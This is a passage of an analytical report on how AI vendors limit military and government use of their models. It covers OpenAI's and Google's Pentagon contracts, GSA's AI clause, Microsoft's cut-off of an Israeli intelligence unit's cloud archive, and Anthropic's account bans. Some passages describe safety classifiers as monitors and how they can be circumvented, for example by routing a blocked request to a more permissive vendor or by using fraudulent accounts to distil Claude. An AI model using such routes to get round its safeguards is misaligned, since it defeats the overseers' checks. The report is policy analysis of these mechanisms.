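| High-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" | The same law and policy |

This matters most for weapons. Directive 3000.09, the department policy the contract cites, requires careful testing and appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon that met the directive's requirements would probably comply with the contract.

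The department can also rewrite its own directives. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so loosening them later would not loosen the contract. This is plausible for the directive, because the contract cites the version dated January 25, 2023. But the sentence on human control has no such date. The contract cites the surveillance laws by their year of passage, such as the FISA Act of 1978. Lawyers normally cite a statute this way even after Congress has amended it, so a government lawyer would have a decent argument that the version in force at the time applies.

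On March 2 OpenAI announced a contract amendment saying the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department also accepts that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Amodei had objected to this use of data brokers' records. The amendment was an improvement because the first version of the contract did not specifically address it.

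The new wording still leaves the department some room. It opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so the government can argue that it only restates the law. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" mean it doesn't protect Americans whose messages turn up while analysts are looking for foreigners. OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. That would keep the system away from the people most likely to do large-scale surveillance. However, OpenAI says only that the department "affirmed" this, and the commitment doesn't appear in the two amended clauses OpenAI quotes.

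### What the safety stack can see and stop

Anthropic could not read the risk scores from Claude Gov or use them to block anything. OpenAI says that its cloud deployment will let it "independently verify" that the department respects the red lines, because it will run and update the classifiers itself. The company criticises other labs for reducing their guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies, which fairly describes Anthropic's position. If the system works as OpenAI describes, the company can see how the department uses its models and stop that use, even on a classified network.

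Some of this was not yet in place when OpenAI announced it. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported, citing The New York Times, that OpenAI was not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses.

OpenAI's argument about weapons also depends mostly on cloud delivery. It will not put models on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as those inside a drone, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on one. This is true of a drone that must keep working after the enemy has jammed its radio link. But a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a drone that still has its link, or to a missile battery on a wired network. Keeping the model in the cloud makes some autonomous weapons impractical, but OpenAI has to rely on its classifiers and the contract to prevent the others.

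OpenAI can change the classifiers because it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack. Its statement is much vaguer about who sees the exchanges they flag. Cleared engineers will work on site, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", so presumably some of them can read those exchanges. But the government decides who gets a clearance and who needs to see a particular operation. An employee who found a breach could not lawfully describe it to a journalist, or even to an OpenAI executive without clearance. The employee could go to an inspector general or a congressional committee, but the person at OpenAI who can end the contract might have to decide whether to do so based only on a summary.

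The workload of reviewing flagged exchanges should be manageable. As an invented example, suppose the department sends 100,000 prompts a day and the classifiers flag one in a thousand. Reading all 100 flagged exchanges at five minutes each would take a little over eight hours, so one or two cleared staff could do it. They would have more difficulty judging the exchanges, because they would lack facts such as whether a list of names belongs to foreign suspects or to American protesters. The amendment makes this harder because staff must now also decide whether any surveillance of Americans was deliberate.

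### Lawful requests and disputes about the law

The published terms don't settle whether OpenAI may block a lawful request. The department has the right to use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI has full discretion over the filters that block requests. The contract makes lawful use subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", a phrase the published extracts don't define. It might include OpenAI's filters, or it might equally mean the department's own procedures.

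OpenAI therefore claims a power that the department said it feared Anthropic having. Emil Michael had warned of a supplier that changes its product during a war, and a company that can update classifiers at will could easily do that. The department may have accepted this from OpenAI because OpenAI never asserted a right to overrule a lawful decision, because the department expected the filters to interfere very little, or because it trusted OpenAI more.

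Disagreements about what the law allows are harder still. The department's lawyers might approve a programme that searches Americans' purchased location data, on the theory that its targets are foreign and any Americans in the data are incidental, while OpenAI's lawyers think it breaks the contract. None of the published terms names a judge or arbitrator to settle the dispute, and the programme would be running in the meantime.

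OpenAI says it could end the contract, "as with any contract", if the department broke the terms, but that it doesn't expect this to happen. To use that right, it would first need to learn of the breach and be confident in its reading of surveillance law, some of which is secret. Standard US procurement contracts also require a supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending, though OpenAI's agreement may differ. Ending the contract would harm the company much more than the department, which has other suppliers and has already punished a vendor that fell out of favour.

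Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". OpenAI argues that it has several layers of protection, whereas Anthropic had mainly a policy, and that its contract, filters and cleared staff back each other up. OpenAI is right that technical control over a hosted model gives better protection than a promise about a model the vendor can't see. But Amodei's criticism has merit on surveillance, because the filters lack the facts needed to identify prohibited uses and the contract largely follows the law. A company that wanted only the appearance of safeguards could have published much the same statement as OpenAI, and nobody outside OpenAI and the government can check how the filters perform.

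OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to every lab, and said it didn't know why Anthropic could not reach the deal. Engadget reported a claim that Anthropic had received the same offer and rejected it. If so, Anthropic gave up a chance to run its own filters in return for clearer wording in a contract it could not monitor.

### Google's and xAI's terms

In late April the department agreed with Google to use its Gemini models on classified networks. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the department may use them for "any lawful government purpose". The full contract is classified, and most public information about it comes from an anonymous source who spoke to The Information, so the details are less certain than those in OpenAI's published extracts.

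According to these reports, the two sides agreed that Google's AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance or run autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". If the contract really has "should" where OpenAI's has "shall", the sentence may express only a hope. It is also unclear whether the oversight condition applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it covers both, the contract would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as somebody supervised it, which can't be what most of Google's staff understood by the limit.

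Two other terms weaken Google's position further. As 9to5Google quotes them, Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". OpenAI doesn't claim a veto over operations either, so the second term is the bigger concession. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) singled it out as the contrast with OpenAI, which keeps full discretion over its safety mechanisms.

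Customers have good reasons to want filters changed. A military hospital may need answers about nerve agents that a vendor would refuse to give a stranger, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem with Claude. "Adjusting" could mean only allowing such answers, but it could also mean turning a filter off. A vendor that has to help adjust a filter whenever the customer asks can't use it to enforce a limit on that customer. The reported wording covers settings and filters but doesn't mention retraining, so refusals that Google trained into Gemini may remain.

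Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent Google's Pentagon deal, called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Fortune, 2026). More than 600 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Google replied that it remained committed to the principle that nobody should use AI for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight.

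Google can still decline a project before it starts. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, Tom's Hardware reported. Refusing requires no monitoring, but it works only when the department has to ask for the vendor's help on a specific project. Once Gemini is available on a classified network, officers can put it to new uses without asking Google.

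Tom's Hardware lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with OpenAI and Google among the vendors that have given the Pentagon broad classified access, and Fortune reported that only Anthropic had refused such terms. Neither report describes any filter or contractual limit that xAI kept.

Cameron Stanley, who heads the department's AI work, said it was important not to rely on any one supplier. Using several suppliers is prudent for a buyer, but it weakens each vendor's safeguards. If OpenAI's classifiers block a lawful request, an officer with access to both systems can send it to Gemini, and if Gemini also blocks it, the department can ask Google to adjust the filter. Over time, the department's limits in practice will probably be those of its most permissive supplier.

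### The General Services Administration's clause

The government has also tried to use standard contract terms to secure broad rights to use the AI it buys. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the federal government buy from. On March 6, three days after Hegseth signed the designation of Anthropic, GSA released a draft clause for AI purchases. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system during the contract "for any lawful Government purpose".

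The draft went further than Hegseth's clause because it dealt with the technology directly. Under the draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms. It also required "eyes off" handling of government data. Vendor staff could view the data only where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and the government would see a record of each viewing. A vendor that suspected an agency of breaking its policy could hardly have investigated without the agency's knowledge.

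Under the one exception to the draft's ban on refusals, a vendor would not have had to retrain its model or alter the weights. The draft would therefore have overridden the usage policy and any filter that enforced it, but left trained refusals in place. This would have given a vendor that cared about a limit an odd incentive to move it from a filter into the weights. A vendor can explain a filter to the customer and correct it within hours, but neither side can inspect a limit in the weights. The D.C. Circuit majority later worried about this kind of limit.

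Smaller companies would have carried much of the legal risk, because the clause made the contractor responsible for its AI provider's compliance. Baker Botts, a law firm, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI provider followed every provision, even though it had bought access under a click-through agreement it couldn't negotiate.

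Contractors objected to the unlimited licence, to a ban on foreign AI components and to GSA's informal way of making the rule, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). GSA extended the comment period and published a new draft on June 17. In the new draft, the licence was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, and to the model's commercially available features. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) called this much improved. Its list of the rights that the licence still gave the government did not include a right to have the model never refuse.

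The change gives vendors a more promising way to protect a limit than a usage policy. If an agency buys a model to summarise benefit claims, the licence doesn't cover searching the same claimants' messages, whether or not the search is lawful. However, this works only if the scope of work is narrow, and a large agency usually writes it. Venable advised AI providers to pay attention to the scope of work if they had concerns about how agencies would use their systems.

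The June draft still drew more than 75 comments. The data analysis company Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but considered some obligations unworkable for open-weight developers, because they can't control who uses a model after release. Nvidia, the chip company, argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

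GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, described the changes since June and did not mention a return to "any lawful Government purpose". The clause took effect on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to its main government-wide contracts on November 6. Formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, is due to follow, but GSA has not announced the dates.

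The clause still takes precedence over a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, so a usage policy can't prohibit a use that the contract allows. The government may suspend a model at any time and may test it for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". The vendor must also report, within seven days, any change that materially weakens the model's guardrails, so the government evidently wants to keep some limits.

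In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version was much less harmful than the first but left officials a little room to try "to force the hand of a vendor". An official might, for instance, call a model ideological because it declined to help with surveillance. The clause doesn't explicitly give officials that power, but the government chooses its own tests and can stop using a model that fails them.

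### Proposals in Congress

Proposals in Congress have mostly sought to limit the department itself. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defence authorisation bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill that month on the department's "secure and accountable" use of AI.

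A law of this kind would help vendors even if it did not mention them. OpenAI's contract bars its models from independently directing weapons where the law requires human control, so a stricter law would automatically tighten the contract. It would also narrow the uses permitted under Google's "any lawful government purpose". Vendors would no longer have to defend their own moral judgement against a defence ministry, but they would still have to find out what the ministry was doing.

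Lawmakers have also worried about vendors having too much power. Tech Policy Press described a section of an annual defence bill that reserves a function for federal employees or the armed forces. The section was apparently a response to companies that wanted to own parts of the Golden Dome missile shield and license them to the Pentagon. Critics feared that a contractor could then restrict or shut off the system for arbitrary reasons. The section did not cover the surveillance and targeting systems, including Maven, that the military already rents this way.

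By mid-October the full House had passed its 2027 defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a common text before Kelly's provision could become law.

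## Microsoft, Google and the Israeli military

Microsoft has switched off part of a military customer's service for breaking its terms, which Anthropic could not do and OpenAI has only reserved the right to do. On September 25, 2025, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI subscriptions of a unit in Israel's Ministry of Defense. According to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*, no major US technology company had previously imposed open sanctions on Israel over the war. Disabling the services was easy because Microsoft owned the machines. The company had much more trouble finding out about the breach, and by the time it acted, the customer had apparently moved most of what mattered.

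### How the breach came to light

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, began storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, in 2022, according to a joint investigation by The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Berger (2025) writes in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that the unit went to an outside company because its own computers could not "bear the weight of an entire population's phone calls".

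Officers could play the calls back later. Sources in the unit told The Guardian that the archive helped them choose bombing targets in Gaza and prepare airstrikes. When they planned to strike someone in a crowded area, they also examined the calls of people nearby. CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance* cites one source who said officers searched the recordings for an excuse to arrest people in the West Bank when they had no good reason to.

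Microsoft had already looked into the ministry once. In May 2025, after employees protested and the press reported on the army's growing use of Azure, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms of service or used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

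The phone calls were stored on Microsoft's own servers, mostly in the Netherlands, but the review missed them.

The Guardian published its investigation on August 6. Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it, with technical help from a consulting firm. The reviewers read financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, according to Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, but never opened the ministry's files. The records supported "elements" of the reporting, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith also thanked The Guardian, because its outside sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

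A storage bill is weak evidence on its own. The Guardian's sources said the calls took up as much as 8,000 terabytes. At 64 kilobits a second, the traditional rate for a digital phone line, that is about 280 million hours of talk, or roughly 50 hours for every Palestinian in Gaza and the West Bank. But the same amount of storage could hold drone video instead, and the bill wouldn't show the difference. Business records are much more useful for testing an accusation that somebody else has made. Once a newspaper has described a huge archive of calls in the Netherlands, records showing that the ministry stored a lot of data there and used AI services make innocent explanations harder to believe.

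Some people at Microsoft may have known more than the accounts showed. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* reports that the internal investigation found several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. The investigation also examined the "conflicting loyalties" that staff in Tel Aviv had experienced after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Microsoft says its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know what kind of data the unit meant to store. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), citing Globes, reports that headquarters investigated whether the Israeli subsidiary had been open enough about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems.

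This raises a doubt about OpenAI's plan to have its security-cleared staff monitor the Department of War. The employees best placed to see what an army is doing are often people it trusts, and sometimes its former members. They may sympathise with the programme too much to report it.

### Customer privacy against monitoring

Smith said two principles had guided the review: Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it does not access customers' content in this type of investigation. It's hard to follow both, because a company that won't look at what a customer stores can enforce a ban on storing certain things only when someone else reports a breach.

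The case for not looking at the files is still strong. Azure's customers include companies and governments all over the world, and if Microsoft opened one ministry's files because of a newspaper article, the others would wonder what might lead it to open theirs. Smith openly said that privacy has "business value". Opening the files would also have meant that strangers at a law firm listened to the private calls of Palestinians whom an army had already spied on.

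However, the privacy Microsoft protected was the ministry's. The people in the recordings had no contract with Microsoft and had never agreed to let anyone store their calls. A rule that always protects the customer's content will sometimes protect evidence of what the customer did to other people.

The use would probably have been easy to judge if anyone had looked. An archive of millions of calls a day from a population under an army's control leaves little room for doubt, unlike a single transcript. The vendor's problem in this case was that it had chosen not to see how its service was being used.

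Microsoft partly got around this by asking the customer to explain its use. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry's representatives a chance to show that their use of the disabled services complied with the terms. This shifts the burden of proof to the customer, so the vendor doesn't have to prove a breach from files it has promised not to read. A customer with an innocent reason for a large bill can give it, but an intelligence agency may be unable to, because the explanation is secret too. The vendor also needs some reason to start asking.

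Microsoft had more control over a separate arrangement. In the weeks after October 7, 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, outside its standard commercial terms, and approved some requests while refusing others. If the customer has to ask each time, the vendor at least learns the stated purpose beforehand. Case-by-case approval can work for a few weeks and a limited set of services, but it would not work for an ordinary cloud subscription. It is also the kind of "approval role" that Emil Michael accused Anthropic of wanting over American operations.

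### What the cut-off achieved

Sources told The Guardian that the archive seemed to have left the Netherlands within days of the August 6 article. If so, most of it was gone about seven weeks before Microsoft disabled anything.

That much data is hard to move discreetly. To send 8,000 terabytes in a week, a customer has to transmit about 106 gigabits per second without pause. Cloud companies routinely measure traffic leaving their data centres, so Microsoft could probably have noticed the transfer without opening any files. It is less clear that Microsoft should have stopped it. Its review had barely started, and freezing an intelligence agency's archive during a war, based on press reports, would have been a far more drastic step than closing some subscriptions in September.

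Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, according to the same sources. Neither the army nor Amazon answered CBS News's questions about the plan. Microsoft's summary mentions the reported plan to use a competing cloud, so the company knew that its decision might only move the data to another provider.

*IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*, Fabian's report for The Times of Israel, quotes Israeli military officials as saying that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, so it lost nothing, and that the army's operational capabilities were undamaged. Officials would have reason to say so even if it were untrue. Globes wrote at the time that the block could harm Israel's security, because the army listens to these calls for talk of planned attacks. But if the backups were complete and another cloud company took the archive,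 the block probably did little harm to Israel's security and brought little relief to the people under surveillance.

Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, including for security and military purposes. In June 2026 Microsoft said it provided software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as language translation, and helped protect Israel's networks against attack. Since the ministry can still buy storage and translation, Microsoft has to notice if the same work starts again under another subscription, and it would be looking at the same kind of business records as before.

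Microsoft has lost business as a result. Globes reported in May that the ministry wanted to renew its contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, and that defence IT units had already moved large parts of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. That would leave Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. Some of this might have happened anyway, because Israel had signed a large cloud contract with Amazon and Google years earlier.

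Berger argues that the affair shows private companies can shut down state surveillance, "not only in theory but also in practice". That seems too strong, because there is no sign that the surveillance stopped. Microsoft withdrew its own machines, which is all it commits to in its policy, and publicly confirmed parts of a story that the military would have preferred to keep quiet. Berger is more persuasive in arguing that governments will learn from the affair to avoid depending on private suppliers, especially foreign ones, for national security work.

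He also asks which services a vendor should cut off. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance programme itself, and not just to hosting it, it isn't obvious why the officers who run the programme should keep Word, Excel and Windows. Microsoft cut off the services closest to the recordings. This was a sensible choice, though the company has never explained it.

### Recordings needed in a terrorism case

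One effect of the cut-off emerged more than a year later, in an American court. US prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, of taking part in the October 7 attacks. The Justice Department's *Gaza man arrested alleged involvement October 7 2023 terrorist attacks* describes him as an operative of the Democratic Front for the Liberation of Palestine, an armed Palestinian group. The evidence includes six recorded phone calls that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, passed to the FBI. They were among 50 recordings it had collected from two of his phone lines on the day of the attacks.

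In October 2026 *EVIDENCE AT RISK*, an article on the US Jewish news site The Yeshiva World, reported, citing court filings, that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the originals of the six recordings since September 2025. A Shin Bet representative had told the FBI that Microsoft had blocked access to the cloud services where they were stored. Al-Muhtadi asked the court to halt authentication of the recordings, in which prosecutors have to show that the files are what prosecutors claim they are. The Yeshiva World had found no ruling on the request.

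The prosecution still has its six recordings. According to CAFE's *Prosecuting October 7th*, the United States obtained them in August 2025, a month before the cut-off. Nobody has reported that Microsoft deleted the originals, but a copy is easier to challenge when nobody can compare it with the original. The defence may also be hurt, since the 44 recordings that the FBI did not receive might contain something in al-Muhtadi's favour.

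The Shin Bet's statement seems to conflict with the army's claim that it lost nothing. Both could be true if the army backed up its own archive and the Shin Bet's files were stored elsewhere, or if the backups preserved the sound but not the original files that a court would want to examine. One of the statements may also be wrong. The army wanted to look unharmed in 2025, and a security service that can't produce a file has an obvious reason to blame the cloud company.

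If the Shin Bet is right, Microsoft's action made evidence about a mass killing unreachable, while most of the archive that Microsoft objected to had already been moved elsewhere. A vendor that can't look at a customer's files can't separate the ones it objects to from the ones a court may need. It could still reduce the damage by first making the storage read-only, so that the customer can copy old files but not add new ones, or by keeping a sealed copy that only a court can open. Either measure would also give a guilty customer more time to move its archive, though Unit 8200 apparently didn't need the extra time.

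### The 2026 reforms and their critics

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026 after the internal investigation, and several other managers left too. Ynet linked Haimovich's departure to violations of the company's ethics code in its dealings with Israeli security bodies. Microsoft France would run the Israeli business for the time being.

In June Microsoft published its final summary. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The company promised work in five areas:

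- Stricter human rights review before it signs contracts related to national security.
- A closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
- Periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security, as a project grows or political circumstances change.
- More guidance to employees on what customers may do with its products and when to raise a question.
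- A channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

These measures gather information from people, either before the sale or from employees afterwards, and don't let Microsoft see anything new inside a customer's account. That is a reasonable approach, given how the breach came to light. An engineer who helps a customer set up a segregated area for millions of phone calls may well have some idea of what it is for, and an anonymous channel lets that engineer report concerns without going to a newspaper. The review of clearances might matter most, if secrecy rules had kept local staff from telling headquarters what they knew. Microsoft says only that employees need clear guidance on the subject.

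The Decoder objected that neither Microsoft nor Covington had examined the data, so it is still unclear exactly what the army stored and how it was used. It also pointed out that the summary left out the departures in Israel, a serious omission in a document about governance.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation had complained in May that Microsoft had not disclosed the full scope of its findings or exactly which services it had suspended. It had joined Amnesty International and three other groups in a letter asking the company to publish the findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. The June summary still identifies the subscriptions and services only as "specified", so outsiders can't check whether Microsoft cut off everything connected with the archive or only the most embarrassing part.

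Even so, EFF gave Microsoft considerable credit for investigating, suspending services and changing its leadership in Israel, and held it up as an example to Google and Amazon. Microsoft's shareholders seem to have been less troubled than its critics, since in December 2025 they rejected a proposal that would have required the company to assess how well its human rights checks work.

After another leak, two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, asked the Dutch data protection authority on December 7, 2026, to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. According to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, the complaint relies on a whistleblower's internal records, which Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed independently.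 The groups say that Microsoft servers in the Netherlands handle monitoring, security and authentication for the app. The regulator has only just received these allegations. Unlike a newspaper, it can require Microsoft to answer questions, and it has authority over the company because the servers are in the Netherlands.

### Project Nimbus

Israel's main government cloud contract is Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal it signed with Google and Amazon in 2021. EFF ended its comments on Microsoft by asking both companies, "If Microsoft can do it, why can't you?" One possible reason is that they agreed in the Nimbus contract not to do what Microsoft did.

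The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in October 2025 on leaked documents about the deal. The documents say that Google and Amazon may not revoke or restrict Israel's access to their clouds, even if company policy changes or Israel's use violates their terms of service. A company that did so would face legal action for breach of contract and heavy financial penalties, according to *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a +972 article republished by The Wire. An Israeli official said there could be "no restrictions" on the kind of information the government moves onto the platforms, including military and intelligence data.

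Arab News' *Google, Amazon agree to Israel's 'wink' demand to signal foreign data access* (2025) describes a further clause, under which the companies would use a secret code to warn Israel if they gave its data to foreign law enforcement. Courts sometimes order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. If the code works as described, Israel would find out anyway and could move any data the investigators had not yet requested.

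The contract is not public. Dawn's *Israel demanded Google, Amazon use secret code to bypass legal obligations*, which relays The Guardian's report, describes Israeli government documents written after the signing. They set out terms that the companies "appear to have accepted". The documents reflect the customer's reading of the deal, and a vendor's lawyers might read the same clauses more narrowly.

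Google and Amazon have denied evading their legal obligations. Google has also said for some time that the ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service, and that the contract isn't aimed at classified or military work involving weapons or intelligence. The claim about military work is hard to reconcile with the Israeli official's "no restrictions" remark. The claim about the terms of service could be true but make little difference, because a vendor can agree not to suspend a ministry that breaks them.

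The Department of War's "any lawful use" clause overrides the vendor's rules, whereas the reported Nimbus terms leave the rules in place but remove the vendor's main means of enforcing them. A usage policy without that means of enforcement may still influence officials who want to keep their word, and employees and campaigners can quote it.

Google and Amazon could presumably still cut Israel off physically, but their contract makes this expensive and the location of the machines would make it harder. Both companies agreed to build data centres in Israel to keep government and security data out of the reach of foreign regulators, and an Israeli court could order the staff there to keep the service running. Microsoft, by contrast, could disable Unit 8200's archive without asking anyone in Israel, because the archive was in the Netherlands. Other governments have begun to worry about their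 own dependence on foreign vendors, particularly since the dispute over the International Criminal Court's Microsoft email.

A vendor that signs such a clause can still investigate and publish what it finds, decline to build custom features, or refuse to renew the contract. But it has less reason to investigate, since a finding would embarrass it without letting it act.

Microsoft's cut-off gave the Israeli military a reason to move more of its work to the two companies that had reportedly agreed never to cut it off. The customer also had its greatest bargaining power at the start, when several suppliers wanted the contract and nobody had yet accused anyone of a breach. Microsoft, one of those suppliers, bid for Nimbus, lost, appealed to a court and then withdrew the appeal. If it had won, it would probably have had to accept the same terms, and Smith would have had no right to disable anything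 in 2025.

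## AI companies that cut off rivals and Chinese-owned firms

When Anthropic sells Claude through its own service, it can read the kind of records that Microsoft chose not to open and close an account without asking anyone. In 2025 it cut off two American companies and then barred all firms under Chinese control. Customers who had signed up under their own names lost access within days. According to Anthropic, several Chinese AI laboratories using other names sent Claude well over a hundred million more requests.

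### Windsurf and OpenAI

Windsurf makes a coding tool that lets programmers choose which AI model to use. In June 2025, days after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models. Windsurf got less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). It stopped offering those models to free users, looked for capacity at other companies that host Claude, and cut the price of Google's Gemini as a stopgap. Programmers with their own Anthropic accounts could still connect them to Windsurf.

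Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying the company, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also mentioned a shortage of computing power (The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025)). Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of a forbidden use. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and by July 16 paying users had direct access to Claude again. A vendor that can cut off a customer for breaking the rules can also do it for business reasons, so even a customer that intends to follow the rules would be prudent to keep a second supplier.

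On August 1 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test GPT-5 before its release. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing products with its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI called its use "industry standard". According to The American Bazaar, Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

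That exception is hard to enforce from the logs. An engineer might give Claude and GPT-5 the same hundred coding problems. This is benchmarking if the scores go into a report, and arguably product development if a colleague uses them to improve GPT-5, but the logged prompts are the same in both cases. OpenAI probably lost little from the cutoff, since it had its own models and released GPT-5 the following week.

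### The ownership rule

Anthropic has never sold Claude in China, but Chinese companies were buying it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations controlled from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate, including any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), no US AI company had limited its sales this way before.

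Anthropic can apply its ban on Chinese-owned firms without reading prompts, because the ban depends on who the customer is, not what the customer does. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to judge ambiguous text, but the ban also excludes many firms that have done nothing wrong. It applies to a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore as well as to a Chinese-owned military contractor.

The rule also depends on customers being honest about who owns them, because a subsidiary that lies can keep its access until someone finds out. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that some people in China already reached Claude and ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Anthropic could demand company documents from every new customer, but that would drive away many legitimate ones. Toner (2026), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee, described the same trade-off between preventing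 misuse and keeping products easy to use, and said that AI companies' efforts against misuse had had "mixed success".

### Copying by Chinese laboratories

Distillation means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over rivals who do it without permission, which saves them much of the cost of developing the same abilities themselves.

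OpenAI began complaining privately about DeepSeek soon after the Chinese company released its R1 model in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that people at DeepSeek were evading OpenAI's restrictions through intermediaries that disguised where requests came from, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three laboratories of sending Claude over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

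The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, with Alibaba's campaign the largest, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The French technology site Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) put the total at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns.

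| Laboratory | Anthropic's disclosure | Exchanges | What the laboratory wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million | Improvements to its Qwen models |

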